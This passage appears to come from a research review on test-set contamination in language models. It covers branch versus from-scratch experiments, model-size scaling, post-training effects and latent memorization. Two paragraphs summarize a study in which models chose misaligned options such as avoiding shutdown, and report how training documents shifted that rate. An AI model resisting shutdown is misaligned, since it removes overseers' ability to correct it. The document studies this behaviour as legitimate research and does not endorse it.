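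The interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the noise of four branches. If each branch has a variance of s², the interaction has a variance of 4s², twice that of a difference between two branches. With the rough noise estimate of 0.4 BLEU from the translation study, the standard error is 0.8 points, so an interaction would have to exceed about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from noise in one language pair. Ten experiments form 45 pairs, and testing them all this way would take 56 branches, compared with the ten needed to run each experiment separately.

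## Do results from branches hold for full training runs and finished models?

Benchmark scores usually describe released models, which differ from experimental branches. A released model may have been trained on test items at any point from the first step onwards, is often much larger than the models used in experiments, and has gone through post-training. Any of these differences could change the size of the effect.

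### From a branch to a run contaminated throughout

If a leak begins after the branch point, a branch can reproduce the full training run exactly. A full run that gets its first test item at the 30% mark is the same as the clean baseline up to then, so if researchers resume the baseline exactly from that point, as Nadkarni and colleagues recommend, the branch is the rest of the full run. It is less certain that branch results hold for leaks that begin earlier. The translation study didn't test these, since even its uniform schedule left the first 30% of training clean.

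Studies that train models from scratch can cover the missing part. Jiang and colleagues mixed test material into the 3.3 billion training tokens of GPT-2-small models. For some models they added only the inputs, such as the article to be summarized, and for others they also added the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. The table shows averages over three seeds for models trained with one copy of each item.

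| Test | Clean | Inputs only | Inputs, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (ROUGE-1) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SST-2 (accuracy, %) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |

The clean models did no better than guessing on MMLU, which has four possible answers per question, or on SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, so those rows are weak evidence. On the other two tests, complete examples raised scores more than inputs alone. This agrees with the translation study, in which full pairs had a much larger effect than source sentences.

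Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained a separate model from scratch for each dose of test data. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Their training text contained up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. The copies replaced ordinary web text at random points throughout the run.

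With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than the clean models did. At about 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less for every number of copies tested, up to 316. The models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

In both kinds of experiment, scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models gained more. The results seem to differ when there are few copies, since a single copy raised the larger translation model's score by 2 BLEU points on average. This may be because BLEU rises when a translation gets even slightly closer to the reference, whereas a MATH solution counts only if the final answer is right.

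The loss on the test solutions, a more sensitive measure, did respond to one copy. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this formula to the losses at each dose:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training computation, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean models, E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained on even one copy already had a loss below that value. E is extrapolated from five small models, but the comparison suggests that a single copy can lower the loss substantially without changing accuracy.

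The experiments also gave different results on transfer. Leaked translations improved the larger model's work on unseen texts, while leaked MATH solutions helped only with the leaked problems. But the clean MATH models could solve almost no problems, so they had little skill to improve.

The same number of copies can make up very different shares of the training text. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the training text for the 344-million-parameter model and 21% for the smallest model. In the translation study, 100 copies of all the WMT pairs would make up only 0.03% of the text, assuming a pair takes about 100 tokens.

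No published experiment appears to have given the same test items, at the same doses, to branches and to models trained from scratch and compared the results. Bordt and colleagues used both methods in one study, but for different purposes. Four copies of the test questions raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points in their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, and by 17 points in the continuation of OLMo-7B. The similarity is misleading because the smaller model saw the questions at random times and was tested at the end of training, whereas the larger one was tested right after the exposure and then lost most of the gain.

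In another near match, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage with higher-quality text. They added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The models answered questions about what an AI assistant should do, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time.

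Adding the documents only during midtraining gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging for late branches. But the full intervention included about 5 billion tokens of these documents before midtraining and 500 million during it. A late intervention therefore changes the amount of data as well as the timing, unless it makes up for the missing documents. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which helps explain why direct comparisons are rare.

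### From small models to large ones

Kocyigit and colleagues found a 2.5-fold difference in inflation between their two models, but two points don't establish a trend because many curves pass through them. The table shows the inflation that four of these curves predict for a model with 64 billion parameters, another eightfold increase in size.

| Assumption | Inflation at 64B, relative to 1B |
|---|---|
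| Growth stops at 8B | 2.5 times |
| Each eightfold increase in size adds the same amount | 4 times |
| Each eightfold increase multiplies inflation by 2.5 | 6.25 times |
| Each extra billion parameters adds the same amount | 14.5 times |

The last assumption fails at high doses. A hundred late copies raised the two models' scores by an average of 5.2 and 14.6 BLEU points, so a straight line would predict a gain of about 90 points at 64 billion parameters. That would put the score above the maximum of 100 in most language pairs. The other three curves are compatible with the data.

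Bordt and colleagues tested four model sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-back questions and how many percentage points higher it scored on the leaked ones.

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +50.8 |
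| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +43.3 |

With four copies, inflation was 2.6 times as high in the 774-million-parameter model as in the 124-million-parameter one, but comparing the two largest models showed no effect of size. The conclusion would therefore have depended on which models were tested. With 144 copies, inflation fell as the models grew. All four models answered at least 95% of the copied questions correctly, so inflation could only shrink as accuracy on the held-back questions rose.

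Model size also matters less when larger models train on proportionately more text. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest, or four times as much. When they used 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model's gain was 2.6 times the smallest's.

This supports the earlier suggestion that the 2.5-fold difference arises partly because the larger translation model was trained on fewer tokens relative to its size (41 per parameter, against 325 for the smaller one). Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination.

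Researchers could test the explanation by training a second small baseline. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 41 billion tokens would match the larger model's ratio of tokens to parameters and take only an eighth as much computation as the existing small baseline. It would need its own complete learning-rate schedule, because *EvoLM* found a gap between full runs and checkpoints taken partway through a longer run. The researchers would also have to choose between matching the number of copies and matching the share of tokens.

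Jiang and colleagues tested one larger model, with 774 million parameters. They included 60 copies of the test items in 19.8 billion tokens of training text, the same share as 10 copies in the small model's text. The ROUGE-1 score rose by only about 1 point, from 27.47 to 28.43, whereas a single copy had raised the small model's score by 4 points. But they trained only one clean and one contaminated larger model, and they changed the learning rate and batch size, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less affected.

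### From a base model to a post-trained one

Kocyigit and Yildirim examined whether contamination that seems to have faded in a base model (one that has finished pre-training but has had no post-training) comes back later. Their continued pre-training experiment, introduced earlier, used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. The contaminated version of each model was trained on five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions near the start.

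The researchers then post-trained both versions in two experiments, using the benchmarks' training questions but none of their test questions. One experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to reproduce worked solutions. The other used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program scored them, mainly for correctness. Training then made the higher-scoring answers in the group more likely.

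The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, then fell back to about the level of the clean models by the end of continued pre-training. The gap reopened after post-training, and the contaminated model led by more than 2 percentage points in every reported comparison except one, the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K after fine-tuning. The largest gap was about 4 points. Fine-tuning usually led to a larger gap than GRPO.

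These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculated the margin of error for a difference in accuracy as

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 50% accuracy the margin is about 3.8 points. For the 500 test problems in MBPP, it is 6.2 points. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably makes the margin too wide because both models answer the same questions. On the other hand, it leaves out variation between training seeds, which would make it wider.

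After GRPO, all four contaminated models led on GSM8K, which is better evidence than any single gap. If each were equally likely to lead or trail, all four would lead one time in 16.

The researchers also tested the models on two unleaked tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Fine-tuning increased the contaminated models' lead only on the leaked tests, which suggests that their scores on those tests were inflated. GRPO increased the lead on both kinds of test, though less on the unleaked ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning can turn some of the leaked material into more general skill.

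That conclusion is uncertain. A model that remembers a GSM8K solution could adapt it to the altered question in GSMPlus without getting better at mathematics in general. HumanEval is a more independent test, but it has only 164 problems, so the same formula gives a margin of almost 11 points at 50% accuracy. The leaked questions also appeared in the prompt format used for the tests, and the researchers suspect that this format contributed to the gains after GRPO. A placebo branch with different questions in the same format could measure the format's contribution.

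Post-training also changed the effect of model size. On mathematics, inflation grew with size in the base and fine-tuned models, but after GRPO it shrank with size and became negative. With only two sizes from each family, this trend is no firmer than the one in the translation study, but it is a reason not to assume that larger released models have more inflated scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a different result from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their models on the MATH training problems and measured the loss on the test solutions. The loss fell in models that had seen few or no copies of the test, stayed the same in the model that had seen ten, and rose in those that had seen more. Fine-tuning therefore narrowed the gap between the clean model and the ten-copy model instead of widening it.

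In 14 of 17 conditions, fine-tuning lowered the loss on altered problems that the models had never seen, though a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the models learned something general about mathematics while forgetting the memorized solutions. They point out that they contaminated models from the start, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim used continued pre-training. The studies also differ in model size and measures, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

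Other changes to training data can also have a different effect after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained one model with extra documents about AI systems that behave badly. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time on the main set of questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After identical post-training, it chose that option less often than the ordinary model. The refusal experiment described earlier showed a similar reversal.

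The benefit of the documents about good behaviour survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had seen these documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Results from other groups vary. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which such effects persisted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the models learned to reason.

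### Can a model remember a test without scoring higher?

The gap that closed and reopened suggests that a base model can keep information that doesn't show up in its score. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, using complex passages that Pythia-1B and the 7-billion-parameter model Amber had each seen only once. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original.

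Most passages were never memorized. For some, though, the model's continuation was more than 50 edits away from the original at one checkpoint and came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 training steps, although the model had not seen the passage again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization.

They then tried to recover such passages from the earlier checkpoint by adding a small amount of random noise to every weight. They repeated this 200 times and kept the closest continuation for each passage. This recovered many of the latent passages, but not passages the model had never seen or had seen but not memorized. Sampling 200 answers from the unchanged model at each of four temperatures, which control the randomness of the output, did not work.

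Some of the later recall may instead come from similar passages that the model saw later in training. The researchers excluded passages that shared a run of at least 30 tokens with other training text, but shorter matches could remain. Their examples include a website disclaimer and an automated message from a chat channel, and text of this kind often recurs with small changes. This objection applies less to the noise experiment, which added no training text.

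A null result in a base model therefore shows only that the exposure did not measurably change the score at that point. Bordt and colleagues also measured accuracy in base models when they found that models can completely forget leaked questions. The latent passages had a much lower loss than the unmemorized ones, which suggests comparing the clean and contaminated models' losses on the leaked items even when their scores are equal. If the contaminated model's loss is clearly lower, it has retained something. If the losses are equal too, researchers can test further by post-training both models in the same way.

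None of this proves that latent memories caused the gap to reopen in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. Duan and colleagues studied word-for-word recall and did no post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim gave both versions of each model continued pre-training in which about a quarter of the text was mathematical. The clean model may have caught up by learning from this material while the contaminated one still remembered some of the test.

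### Starting from a finished public model

Finished models are useful for studying contamination because they can already solve many of the problems. A small model trained from scratch may be too weak to show how contamination and real skill interact. But continuing to pre-train a finished model differs from running a branch that resumes the original run.

| | Branch from the middle of a run | Continued pre-training of a finished model |
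|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Continues from its value at the checkpoint | Often low, to match the end of the original run |
| Schedule | Continues | Restarts, usually with a warm-up |
| Optimizer state | Restored | Usually starts empty |
| Background text | The original batches | A new mixture |
| Earlier exposure to the test | Searchable if the training data are public | Often unknown |

A low learning rate slows both learning and forgetting, so the final effect could be larger or smaller than in a true branch. To avoid overstating the effect, Kocyigit and Yildirim trained on 23 billion more tokens after the exposure, which gave the models time to forget. This came to 46 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but fewer than 6 for the largest.

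The restart matters more because the test items appeared in the first 500 steps, which included the warm-up. The public releases of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 contain the weights but not the optimizer state, so Adam's running averages restarted from zero. At a common setting, the average of squared gradients keeps 0.999 of its previous value at each step. In an uninterrupted run, gradients from before the test items would still account for 61% of that average after 500 steps (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). After a restart, the average depends entirely on the new batches and is noisier at first. The comparison between the two versions is still fair, but a true branch might have responded differently to the same items.

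Kocyigit and Yildirim call the starting models clean, but the models' developers have not released the training data, so outside researchers cannot check it for GSM8K or MBPP. If that data included the tests, post-training could have restored memorized answers in both versions, and the reopened gap between them would understate the total effect of contamination.

An open model with saved checkpoints avoids most of these problems. Researchers could branch from the middle of its original run, train a clean and a contaminated version to the end of the learning-rate schedule, and then post-train both. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe their short continuations as continual pre-training, not full pre-training. Completing the schedule would remove much of that difference, but the branches still could not include a leak from before the branch point.
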